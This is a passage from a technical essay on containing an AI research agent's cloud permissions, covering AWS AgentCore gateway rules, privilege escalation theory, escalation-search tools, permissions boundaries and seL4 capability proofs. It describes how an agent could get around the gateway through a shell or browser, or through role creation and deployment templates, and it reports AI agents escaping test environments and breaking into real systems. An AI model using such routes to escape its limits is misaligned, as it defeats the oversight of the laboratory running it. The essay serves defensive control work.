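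When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway also leaves out those that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that a tool stays on the list if the rules would permit it in at least some circumstances, so the gateway may still refuse a particular call to a listed tool. AWS argues that an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't know about. Hiding tools probably prevents some pointless or harmful attempts, but an agent could learn a tool's name from a document or another agent, so the limit on what it can do comes from refusing the call.

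The gateway refuses calls only if someone has switched enforcement on. According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, a mode called LOG_ONLY records whether the rules would have allowed each call but doesn't enforce the decision. Administrators can also apply this mode to a single rule. The mode is useful for testing new rules, but if a laboratory forgot to switch it off, those rules would block nothing, even if the proof about them was correct.

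### Requests that bypass the gateway

AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, and also says that it covers the tool traffic routed through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires all traffic to pass through the gateway, but in AgentCore's standard configuration a good deal of it can go around.

AWS's *Tools* describes what an agent can use in the "harness", AWS's ready-made software for running agents. Every session includes a shell, which runs typed commands, and a tool for editing files, unless the customer restricts the list. Customers can add a web browser, a code interpreter, and tool servers that the agent contacts directly. The agent can use all of these without going through the gateway. Sessions also run on the public network by default, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*. Even for traffic that passes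 through the gateway, the rules apply only to tool calls, so agents can always read the prompts and data that a tool server offers.

Suppose the research agent has a launch tool behind the gateway, restricted to g-small, and also has a shell. It can use the shell to request a g-medium directly from AWS. This request bypasses the gateway, so only the AWS engine checks it, using the policies on the session's role. If that role can't launch machines, AWS refuses. But if someone gave the role broad permissions, believing the gateway would enforce the limit, the agent gets the g-medium.

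A request to another cloud provider would not go through either checkpoint. If the agent has a browser, a public network connection and a way to pay, a proof about its AWS permissions does not cover what it might rent elsewhere.

The laboratory can close most of these routes through configuration:

- It can give permission to launch machines to the launch tool's own role and withhold it from the agent's role. A direct request from the shell then fails.
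- It can list the allowed tools explicitly and leave out the shell and the browser.
- It can run the session in a private network that has no route to the internet.
- If the agent needs to run code, the laboratory can use the code interpreter's sandbox mode. AWS's *Resource management* says that this mode gives limited access to AWS services, such as storage, while the public mode opens the internet.

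The list of allowed tools restricts only which tools the model can choose. AWS has a separate operation that runs a command in the session without involving the model, and the list doesn't affect it. AWS advises customers who want to block such commands to withhold permission for that operation.

Customers can also place a gateway in front of the agent, a pattern that AWS's *runtime security best practices* describes as common. The gateway controls who may call the agent, but not what the agent then does with its shell.

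Another approach is to put the rules at the edge of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent's code runs. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell is adopting Cedar for its sandbox rules, including those for network access. A checkpoint at the sandbox's edge can catch a connection whether it comes from a tool or a typed command, but it may have less information about the connection's purpose. A rule that lets the agent contact AWS doesn't by itself distinguish a request to read a file from one to launch a machine, so the laboratory would still need its AWS policies. AWS has also kept adding checks on tool calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that uses automated reasoning to block calls that violate a company's policies.

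### What the laboratory has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must behave as assumed for a proved limit to hold. AWS and the customer divide responsibility for it. AWS handles the hardware, the isolation between sessions and operating system patches, while the customer handles access rules, network settings and the safety of commands run in a session.

For the research agent's limit of one machine type, the layers are roughly these:

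| Layer | What must be true | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The written limit | It says what the laboratory means | People read it |
| Zelkova and its solvers | When they find no offending request, none exists | Testing and years of use |
| The model of how policies combine | It matches AWS's engine | About 1,500 test cases |
| The AWS engine | It follows its specification, and the specification is right | A proof, tests of the compiler, 10^15 live requests |
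| The service that launches machines | It consults the engine about every launch and reports the machine type correctly | AWS's ordinary engineering |
| The gateway and Cedar | The rules are in force and apply to every call of the launch tool | A proved model, tested code, the laboratory's settings |
| The session's virtual machine and network | The agent's code can get out only by the permitted routes | AWS's isolation and patching, the laboratory's settings |
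| Keys and passwords | The agent can't obtain any that belong to someone else | The laboratory's care in storing them |
| Administrators | Nobody loosens the rules by mistake or under deception | Procedures and review |

The fifth layer, which is easy to overlook, is whether each service calls the engine for every request. Each AWS service builds the engine into its own software, so the proof covers only what happens once the service calls it. If a service failed to call the engine before some rarely used operation, the agent's request would go through unchecked, even though the engine itself worked correctly.

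The core of the AWS engine, with 2,751 lines of working code, comes close to the small checkpoint that Anderson wanted, but everything listed in the table is too large when taken together, because it includes operating systems, network equipment and people.

The laboratory can make the base smaller by setting the limit in the AWS role policies. If the policies on both the agent's role and the launch tool's role allow only g-small, AWS will reject a request for a larger machine even if Cedar has a bug or the gateway has a wrong setting. The gateway then adds protection, but the limit no longer depends on it.

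### Agents that can find flaws

Designers of access control can't assume that AI agents won't search for bugs in the system's software, an assumption they could make about ordinary users for most of the field's history. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through an internal service they were permitted to use, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

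Greater ability helps an agent against some layers of the table but not others. If the proof checker is sound, no agent will find an input on which the proved Dafny code in the AWS engine departs from its specification. But an agent can look for a mistake in the specification, or turn to the layers that rest on testing and careful configuration, where greater ability does help. The laboratory also has to count every internal service the agent can reach as part of the trusted base, even one that has nothing to do with launching machines.

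The same ability reduces the work needed to write proofs. The AWS engine took a large team four years, and the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

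If this continues, more rows of the table could rest on proofs within a few years, giving defenders guarantees that attackers couldn't undo by searching harder for flaws. However, the properties in Anthropic's report are narrower than those of the AWS engine. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because attackers commonly use memory errors to take control of programs. But it doesn't prove that the library does everything it should, and it wouldn't stop an agent from using a correctly working service for a purpose its owner never considered.

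### How much safety can proofs provide?

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control over AI that is far more capable than people. Their main reason is that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to find the proofs, which people can verify with a simple checker. They want to extend the method from software to hardware, with devices that check a proof of compliance before acting.

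*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The laboratory's check of its AWS policies has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the description of how AWS decides requests, its specification is the written limit, and its verifier is the solver.

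Later that year, Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For the threats that people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a nearly detailed enough model or the measurements to feed into it. Dickson also doubts that a system could come with a safety certificate that others could simply check, because somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to confirm that it still matched the description.

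Ammann replied to this and other criticisms in 2025, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Supporters of the approach argue that a model can leave out detail and still be useful if it errs on the side of caution, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will hold without modelling every atom. They also stress that it may be enough to verify a system's outputs, without proving anything about the inside of a neural network.

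Permission boundaries are a favourable case for the supporters. Access requests and policies are both strings of symbols, and nobody has to model biology or predict what the agent will want, because AWS can refuse a request without knowing why the agent made it. The seven mismatches in the AWS engine show that the description can still be wrong, but AWS could find them by comparing two programs on the same requests, and no similar test exists for a model of an epidemic.

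Dickson's objection has more force at the edges of the laboratory's system, where containing the agent depends on physical hardware and a human administrator decides whether to approve a plausible request. Dickson also predicted that advances in AI wouldn't help much in time, because the hard part is describing and measuring the world, which better theorem proving doesn't do. The rapid progress of 2026 weakens this prediction for software, where the code supplies most of the description, but has less bearing on the physical world. Claude can prove that a library has no memory errors up to some input size, but a proof about the laboratory's network still depends on someone having correctly recorded which machines are connected to it.

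## Can an agent gain new permissions through steps that are each allowed?

A proof about today's policies can show that AWS will refuse the research agent a g-medium now. But if the agent is allowed to create roles or edit policies, one permitted request can change what AWS will allow next, and the proof no longer covers the account's policies. Gaining permissions through a series of permitted steps is called privilege escalation.

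The laboratory therefore has to ask what the agent could gain permission to do, as well as what it may do now. Shevrin and Margalit give an example in which the answers differ. A role called Admin in department 2 may create and edit any role in that department except itself. A storage bucket holds classified files, and its policy denies them to everyone outside department 1. Admin can't read the files or change its own permissions, but it can create a new role, give that role control over storage, and act as that role. The bucket's policy also stops the new role from reading the files, but not from deleting the policy. Once the policy is gone, AWS lets the new role read the files. The attack takes five requests, and AWS correctly allows each one under the rules in force at that moment.

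### Rights as a table that commands can change

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, study the general form of this problem. They describe access rights as a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the rights that one subject has over one object.

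Commands change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting one, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. In one of their examples, anyone may create a file and becomes its owner, and owners may give other people the right to read it. If Sam creates a file called Data and lets Joe read it, the table gains a column for Data, with "own" in Sam's row and "read" in Joe's.

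A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks it. By this definition, Sam's gift to Joe is a leak even though Sam intended it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before running the test. The laboratory would remove its administrators, who can give the agent anything they like, and ask what the agent and the other programs could do without them.

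### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can decide safety for every table and every set of commands. They constructed commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simplified computer that follows fixed instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. They then used the known result that no program can always tell whether such a machine will ever reach its final state.

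Suppose the first four cells of a tape hold W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q, reading the X. Each cell becomes a subject that owns the next one. The second subject has a right called "X" over itself, which records the symbol, and a right called "q", which records the machine's state and position. If the machine's instructions are to write Y, move left and enter state p, the matching command checks that the second subject has the rights q and X, replaces them with Y, and gives the first subject the right p. When the machine moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

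The commands simulate the machine step by step, and the right that stands for its final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

Safety can remain hard to decide when the commands are simpler. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list a later result that safety stays undecidable even when commands never remove anything. If commands can't create new subjects or objects, the table has only finitely many possible contents, so a program can decide safety. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, like comparing policies with wildcards.

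Harrison and colleagues did find an easier case, in which every command performs just one basic operation. Such a command can't both create an object and enter a right over it, so it can't mark the new object to distinguish it from others. One new subject is then as useful to an attacker as a thousand. This let them limit the length of the shortest sequence that prepares a leak:

length ≤ *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

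where *g* is the number of kinds of right, and *s* and *o* are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. With five kinds of right, three subjects and ten objects, the limit is 221 commands, and a program can search everything up to that length. The search may be slow, because the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the question, and every known method for NP-complete problems can take exponentially long.

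Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of NP-completeness and gave a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The original proof had assumed that removing rights never matters to safety, but it can, because a right that someone deletes and then restores counts as leaked.

Even so, systems this simple are of little practical use. Creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two operations.

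Harrison and colleagues' theorem rules out a single method of checking safety that works for every system. They noted that a particular system may still have a proof of safety, and that designers can look for classes of system that are easier to check.

### A simpler model with a fast test

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a test for whether a subject can gain a given permission in the take-grant model, a class of systems that share one fixed set of rules. The test's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

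The model is a graph. Its nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. An arrow from one node to another is labeled with the rights that the first has over the second. A subject with the "take" right over a node can copy any right the node holds. A subject with the "grant" right over a node can give that node any right the subject holds. A subject can also create a new node, giving itself any rights over it, and can give up rights it already has.

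*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) works through a four-node example in which a right moves backwards along an arrow. In the laboratory's terms, suppose a build service may launch large machines from a pool. The agent has only the grant right over the build service, so it can give rights to the service but can't take any from it. The fourth node is a folder that doesn't exist yet.

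| Step | Resulting right |
|---|---|
| The agent creates a folder | The agent has take and grant over the folder |
| The agent grants a right to the service | The service has grant over the folder |
| The service grants a right to the folder | The folder holds the right to launch from the pool |
| The agent takes that right from the folder | The agent may launch from the pool |

Between two subjects that cooperate, then, the direction of the arrow makes no difference. If every node can act, the agent can therefore obtain a right whenever some node already holds it and a path of take and grant arrows connects that node to the agent, whichever way the arrows point (Bishop, 1988, *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*). A program can check for such a path in a single pass through the graph.

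The direction of the arrows does matter when a passive object lies between two subjects. A shared folder connects two programs if one can put rights into it and the other can take them out. If both can only take rights out, neither can use the folder to pass rights to the other. The full theorem lists which combinations of arrows allow rights to pass.

The test stays fast even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. A new node starts out connected only to its creator, so it can't join two parts of the graph that weren't already connected.

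All this assumes that everyone cooperates, which may be too pessimistic. Snyder therefore also defined theft, in which the nodes that hold a right at the start never grant it to anyone, although they may help in other ways. Theft is possible only if the thief can obtain the take right over one of those holders. Nobody has the take right over the build service, and the rules can't introduce it, because they only copy existing rights over an existing node. So the agent can't steal the launch right. It gets the right only if the service hands it over in the third step, and the laboratory can rule that out by establishing one fact about the service's behaviour. (The service could still launch a large machine on the agent's behalf, with no right changing hands.)

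### Searching for chains in AWS

The take-grant model does not include AWS's explicit denials, conditions and name patterns. Shevrin and Margalit built a more detailed model and ran it through a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

Their model contains the organisation's identities, resources and policies, and a list of the identities whose credentials the attacker holds. It also contains AWS's rules for deciding requests and the effect of each relevant action. To keep the number of states manageable, they give every policy three versions (original, updated and deleted). An updated policy allows everything, because they assume an attacker who can edit a policy will make it as permissive as possible. The model also reserves a fixed number of empty slots for resources the attacker creates.

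In this threat model, the attacker starts with the credentials of at least one identity and knows every resource in the organisation. Credentials don't expire during the attack, and firewalls never block the attacker. These assumptions suit an AI agent quite well, because the laboratory gives the agent its credentials at the start and the agent can patiently try combinations that a person might not think of.

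The program writes a formula that has a solution if the attacker can reach the target in one step, then passes the formula to a solver. If there is no solution, the program writes a formula for two steps, then three, and so on. A solution lists the attacker's requests in order.

The order of steps matters because an attacker may have to lose one permission to gain another. On AWS, attaching a policy can grant one permission and deny another at the same time. Suppose the only policy that would let the agent launch a g-medium also denies it access to storage. The agent then has to fetch anything it needs from its files before it attaches the policy. Some analyses of network attacks leave out this possibility because they assume that an attacker never loses an ability and can collect everything within reach.

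Finding an attack can be hard even if permissions only accumulate. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024) make that assumption in *Leveraging AI Planning For Detecting Cloud Security Vulnerabilities* and show that the problem is still NP-hard. In their model, an identity can take on only one role during an attack, so one choice may rule out another. They searched for attacks with a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. On 14 companies' real AWS configurations, it found kinds of attack that industry tools had missed.

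Shevrin and Margalit's search was fast enough for regular use. On a laptop, with accounts of 200 to 700 resources, it found one-step attacks in about four to six seconds and five-step attacks in 14 to 38 seconds. Finding a two-step attack across 80 accounts took six and a half minutes. They got this speed by turning every text comparison into a true-or-false variable before running the solver. A version that left the text comparisons to the solver didn't finish any five-step searches within 20 minutes.

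A security team at a large financial institution then tried the tool on about 100 accounts that it was preparing for use. The team asked 141 questions about who could reach a given resource, and the tool found at least one route for 99 of them. Most routes had a single step, and some of those were intended. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. In one case, someone had copied a policy from another account and left the old account number in a rule that denied certain actions to a role. As a result, the rule didn't apply to the role with the same name in the new account.

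For the other 42 questions, the tool found no route of ten steps or fewer. It couldn't rule out longer routes, because Shevrin and Margalit left out the part of the algorithm that could prove none exist. They also acknowledge that their model lacks some AWS actions and simplifies others, so it can miss real attacks and report false ones.

### Five ways for permissions to spread

Shevrin and Margalit took many of their actions from a published list of known escalation methods. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, started from the AWS documentation instead. For the current version of their paper, they and their colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and picked out those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They grouped these into 219 templates, each of which names a type of source, a type of recipient, and the operations that can connect them.

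| Category | How an identity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone asks AWS directly to give it more | 15 |
| Delegation | Someone uses a service to change what it may do | 149 |
| Inheritance | It joins a group or takes on a role that already has them | 6 |
| Code execution | It runs code on something that has permissions of its own | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another identity's login details | 7 |

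More than two thirds of the templates involve delegation. An administrator who guards only the operations that explicitly edit users, roles and policies would miss most of those templates. Hu and Khurshid say that Shevrin and Margalit's model doesn't cover delegation.

The analysis treats permissions as something that flows between identities. If A(e) is the set of permissions that identity e has, one round of the calculation gives

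A′(e) = A(e) ∪ ⋃ A(f), taken over every f with an active flow to e

so each identity keeps what it has and adds whatever its sources have. The program repeats this until a round changes nothing, which is called a fixed point. It must reach one eventually, because the sets only grow and the number of permissions is finite. The program then checks whether the attacker can use any of its permissions to switch on another flow. If so, it switches the flow on and calculates again.

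Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. The attacker controlled a cloud machine. Its role had no access to the records, but the machine could take on a second role that did. The first calculation assigns the machine all of its own role's permissions, including permission to take on the second role. Using that permission enables a new flow, and the next calculation gives the machine access to the records.

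Amazon looks for similar chains in its own services before they launch. Xu, Guo and colleagues describe a case with three roles in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*. The first role can take on the second, and the second can take on the third, which can attach policies to the first. Nobody has given the first role permission to edit itself, but it can do so through the other two. Their tool uses Zelkova to work out which identities can reach which, then searches the resulting graph. It can check more than 600 million resources a day. Engineers marked 0.1% of all its findings as wrong and 7% as not useful, mostly because another safeguard already dealt with the problem.

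Hu and Khurshid tested their program on 533 configurations, each containing an escalation. A language model wrote 500 of them based on documented attacks, 31 came from a public collection, and two came from real companies. The program found every escalation. Three older tools missed 12% to 26% of the escalations in the model-written configurations and 29% to 39% of those in the public ones. All three also missed both real cases, where the chains had five or more steps.

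This is a clear improvement on tools that look for a short list of known patterns, but it doesn't show that the 219 templates are complete. A test can include only the kinds of escalation that its makers knew about, and these tests included only two real configurations. Every configuration contained escalations, so the tests didn't measure false alarms either. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms can't occur, because the program reports a chain only after checking every step in it.

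Another version of the program is for outside auditors, since a company may not want to show them its whole configuration. It sends the company one query at a time about who has which permission, and the company may decline to answer. It found both real escalations within 60 queries but missed 27% of the model-written ones even with 100.

### A limit that survives every step

A search for attacks has to stop somewhere, but an agent can keep going. The laboratory can avoid searching by proving an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that no permitted step can break. The proof has three parts:

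1. The invariant holds now.
2. If it holds and AWS allows a request from the agent, it still holds afterwards.
3. While it holds, AWS refuses the agent every unapproved machine.

Together these cover chains of any length, because if the invariant holds now, it holds after one step, and therefore after two, and so on. Model checkers can use a similar argument, called induction, which Shevrin and Margalit left out.

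Suppose the laboratory wants the agent to create roles for the small programs it writes, and to choose those roles' policies. A suitable invariant is that every identity the agent can act as carries the laboratory's permissions boundary, and that nobody has changed the boundary's text. The boundary permits only g-small launches and a short list of other actions, and explicitly denies everything else so that a resource policy can't grant access the boundary doesn't permit.

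Four conditions written into the boundary keep the invariant true:

- The agent may create a role only if the same request attaches this boundary to it.
- The agent may not remove or replace the boundary on any role.
- The agent may not edit the text of the boundary.
- The agent may take on a role, or assign one to a machine or service that runs its code, only if the role carries the boundary. The laboratory can arrange this by reserving a name prefix for such roles.

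The boundary must also forbid creating users and resetting anybody's login details, which would give the agent other identities to act as.

Under these conditions, the agent can give the roles it creates any policies, since the boundary limits the permissions of every such role. The proof is also much shorter, because the laboratory doesn't need to predict which policies the agent will write. It only has to check the boundary's text, which an SMT solver can do with the same implication check as before. For example, the solver can search for a role-creation request that the boundary allows but that doesn't attach the boundary to the new role. If no such request exists, the first condition holds for every role the agent might create.

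Leaving out the first condition produces the same weakness as in Shevrin and Margalit's example. The agent creates a role with no boundary, gives it a policy that allows all machine types, and uses that role to launch a g-medium. The boundary on the agent's original role is still in place and unchanged, so an administrator checking only that role would find nothing wrong. If only the second condition is left out, the attack takes one more step, because the agent has to create the role with a boundary and then remove the boundary.

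An organisation-wide limit needs fewer conditions. A service control policy applies to every user and role in an account, including those the agent creates later, so nobody has to attach it to each new one. If the policy denies all launches except g-small, the main thing left to prove is that nothing the agent controls can change the policy or remove the account from the policy's scope. But the policy also restricts everyone else in the account, so it works best if the agent has its own account.

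### Operations that the model leaves out

The second part of the proof covers every request that AWS allows, so it depends on knowing what each request does. Some simplifications are harmless. Shevrin and Margalit's program treats a condition it doesn't recognise as met in a rule that allows access and as unmet in a rule that denies it. Both assumptions favour the attacker, so a mistake about a condition leads to a false alarm. But leaving out an operation removes a step that the attacker could take, so the analysis may report that a limit holds when it doesn't.

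Suppose the boundary also lets the agent edit a template that lists its project's resources. A deployment service reads the template and creates whatever it lists, using the service's own permissions. The agent adds a role without a boundary to the template. AWS allows the service to create the role because it checks the service's permissions, which are broader than the agent's. If the new role is under the reserved prefix and lets the agent assume it, the invariant fails even though all four conditions hold. A model that omits delegation would not detect this failure because it would represent the edit only as an ordinary change to a file.

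Hu and Khurshid's list reduces this risk for the operations that exist today. As AWS adds services, someone has to review the new operations and write templates for them. Until then, the analysis can miss an escalation that uses a new operation, and its output won't show the omission.

The laboratory can rely less on such a list by keeping the boundary short. If the boundary names 12 actions and denies the rest, the laboratory only has to understand the effects of those 12. A wildcard removes this advantage because it also allows any matching actions AWS adds later.

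## Does capability-based design give a stronger limit?

An agent on AWS can request any machine type and any of more than 14,000 operations, so the limit holds only if the rules correctly allow or deny every request. Capability-based systems avoid most of these decisions, because a program can request only things it already holds a reference to.

In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) credits the word "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 paper, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. The operating system typically prevents forgery by keeping capabilities in tables that programs can't edit directly, and a program picks a capability by its position in the table.

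### Names and references

The access matrix that Harrison and colleagues studied can describe either kind of system. An access control list stores one column of the matrix, which shows the users who may use a given file, while a list of capabilities stores one row, which shows the files that a given program may use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes many researchers' conclusion that the two designs are equivalent. It argues that the matrix doesn't show how a program indicates which resource it wants, or how the entries may change.

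In an identity-based system, a program can name any resource, and the system checks whether the program's account may use it. AWS works this way even though it attaches some policies to roles rather than to resources. The agent names a machine type, and AWS checks whether the agent's role may use it. Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. The agent has this kind of authority because every request it sends carries all of its role's permissions, whatever the request is for.

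In a capability system, the reference that identifies a resource also carries the right to use it. If the agent holds a reference to a launcher that starts only g-small machines, it cannot express a request for a g-medium.

The two designs also differ in how finely they divide rights. People maintain access control lists, so the lists name things people can track, such as user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system in which every running program had its own entry, whereas all capability systems treat running programs separately. An agent in a capability system can start a helper to sort files and give it a reference to one folder and nothing else.

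### How far references can travel

A program can obtain a reference in three ways. It can create an object, which gives it the first reference to that object. It can receive references from its creator when it starts. Or another program can send it a reference. If program A holds references to both program B and object C, it can send B its reference to C.

These rules limit what any program can ever reach. Draw a line between two objects whenever one holds a reference to the other, and let *C*(*p*) be everything connected to program *p* by a chain of lines. When Alice introduces Bob to Carol, she adds a line between them, but they were already connected through her. As in the take-grant model, creating an object can't join two separate groups either, even if its creator gives it references at the start. This gives

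what *p* can ever reach ⊆ *C*(*p*) now ∪ whatever members of *C*(*p*) create later

The argument doesn't depend on how the programs behave, so it holds even for an agent that tries everything. It also needs only three rules, whereas Hu and Khurshid needed 219 templates to describe how permissions spread on AWS.

Like the take-grant test, the bound assumes that everyone cooperates, so it can be much too loose. A designer can tighten it by letting some connections carry data but no references. The last term is another weakness, because if creating things uses up no resources, limiting what an agent can reach doesn't limit how many things it can acquire.

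### Memory as something a program holds

The operating system kernel seL4 addresses this second weakness for computer memory. It is a microkernel, so only a small core runs with full control of the hardware. Drivers, file systems and everything else run as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for mainstream operating systems.

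At startup, seL4 sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first program capabilities to the rest, which is called Untyped memory. To use a region of it, a program must hold a capability to that region and call an operation named Retype, which turns the region into smaller Untyped regions or into objects such as threads, page tables and communication channels. The new pieces can't overlap or extend beyond the original region, and the kernel won't reuse memory that an existing object still occupies.

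Suppose the laboratory runs the agent's code on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory and gives the agent one capability to 16 gigabytes of Untyped memory. The agent may divide this memory among any number of helper programs, but each helper's data and the kernel's records about that helper must fit within the same 16 gigabytes. Once all 16 gigabytes are in use, Retype fails.

Most kernels keep their own records in a shared pool of memory, so a program can use up that memory by making the kernel track more things. Heiser explains that seL4 has no such pool, and a program must supply the memory for anything it asks the kernel to record.

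An Untyped capability is a limited supply, and dividing it doesn't produce more. Using an AWS permission, however, doesn't reduce it. After launching a thousand g-small machines, the agent has the same permission to launch another, so something else has to count them.

### What the seL4 theorems prove

*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, 2008) proves that programs on seL4 can't get around such an arrangement by exchanging capabilities. The paper uses a variant of the take-grant model with four rights: read, write, grant and create. The create right represents Untyped memory, and nothing can create an object without it.

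Two objects are connected if either has the grant right over the other, and a subsystem is a set of objects joined by chains of these connections. The main theorem is that a subsystem's rights over any existing object can never exceed the rights it holds now, whatever sequence of operations its programs carry out. So if the agent's subsystem starts without a capability to some region of memory, it never gets one.

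The proof shows that this limit is an invariant. Reading and writing data don't move capabilities, and no other operation can join two separate subsystems. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

The laboratory must mainly ensure that no grant right connects the agent's subsystem to the rest of the machine, in either direction. The two sides may still exchange data. The setup program can hand out the memory and then exit, so that it can't give the agent more later.

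The 2008 result had two gaps. First, creating an object in the model uses nothing up, so a program with the create right can create any number of objects. The theorem therefore establishes which regions of memory the agent can use, but the 16-gigabyte figure depends on the rules for Retype. Second, Elkaduwe and colleagues had only sketched how to connect their model to the kernel's code.

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems that hold for both a model of the seL4 kernel and its C code. Each component of a system has a label, and a policy lists the rights that each label may have over the others. Integrity means that every call to the kernel changes only what the policy allows the calling component to change. Authority confinement means that the capabilities in the system stay within the policy after every call. The theorems apply to the C code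 because an earlier proof had shown that the code follows the kernel's specification.

Two earlier attempts to link the kernel directly to the take-grant model failed because a single seL4 call can correspond to several take-grant steps, and a capability needed for one step may have moved or disappeared during another. The new proof avoided this problem by comparing the kernel with a fixed policy, and it took about ten person-months.

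The theorems hold only for policies that meet certain conditions. The running component must not have full control over a component with another label, and components that can pass capabilities to each other generally have to share a label. Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels. The device's router is a large, untrusted copy of Linux, and the theorems limit what it can do without anyone examining its code. A small manager program replaces the router whenever the user switches networks. The manager needs access to both networks, so it fails the conditions, and someone must verify its behaviour separately.

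If a program gave the agent extra memory on request, the laboratory would have to prove that the program's code never gives out too much, as with this manager. Allocating the memory once is simpler but less flexible.

### The state of the proofs in 2026

The proofs cover particular versions of seL4 on particular processors. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were completed in 2026. Older Arm processors and 64-bit RISC-V processors already had them. For both, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also reports a proof that the compiled program matches the C code. For 64-bit x86 processors, which are common in cloud servers, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the code follows the specification but no proof of integrity.

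Heiser adds that the proofs apply to a single processor core and assume the hardware works correctly. They also don't cover the hardware that restricts which memory a device may access. This matters for AI workloads because graphics processors and network cards read and write memory directly. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that either such a device's driver must be verified or a verified component must check its memory accesses.

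Some of the proofs' assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program crash the whole system by performing a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The flaw affected verified versions for older Arm processors because the proofs assume that cache operations work. Any program with Untyped capabilities, which the laboratory's agent would have, could gain the access needed to trigger it. The crash wouldn't have given the agent more memory.

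Another flaw fixed in the same release was worse, though it affected only an unverified x86 version. It let a virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run its own code with the kernel's full privileges, which would have removed every limit on the machine. The developers then audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the next release fixed further problems, several of which Anthropic had reported. A laboratory that wants the guarantee has to choose a verified configuration, even if an unverified one runs faster or supports more hardware.

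### Storage and processor time

KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system that Norman Hardy described in 1985, applied the same idea to disk storage and processor time. A KeyKOS program needed a reference to an object called a space bank to obtain storage. The program could create a smaller bank with its own limit and give that bank to another program. Storage issued by the smaller bank also counted against the larger one, and destroying a bank could recover everything it had issued.

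Processor time came from meters, which also formed a hierarchy. A program could run only while its own meter and every meter above it had time left. If the laboratory gave the agent a meter with ten hours, the agent could start a hundred helpers, but together they would get only ten hours.

A newer version of seL4 limits the rate at which a program can use processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of the processor. This prevents a program from crowding out others but doesn't limit its total processor time, so an agent with that limit could use 20% of the processor for years. Developers have proved that this version's code follows its specification on RISC-V, and the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress.

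### Tokens that can only get narrower

A kernel can protect its tables of capabilities only on one machine. When a program sends requests across a network, a capability has to be a piece of data, and cryptography has to prevent forgery.

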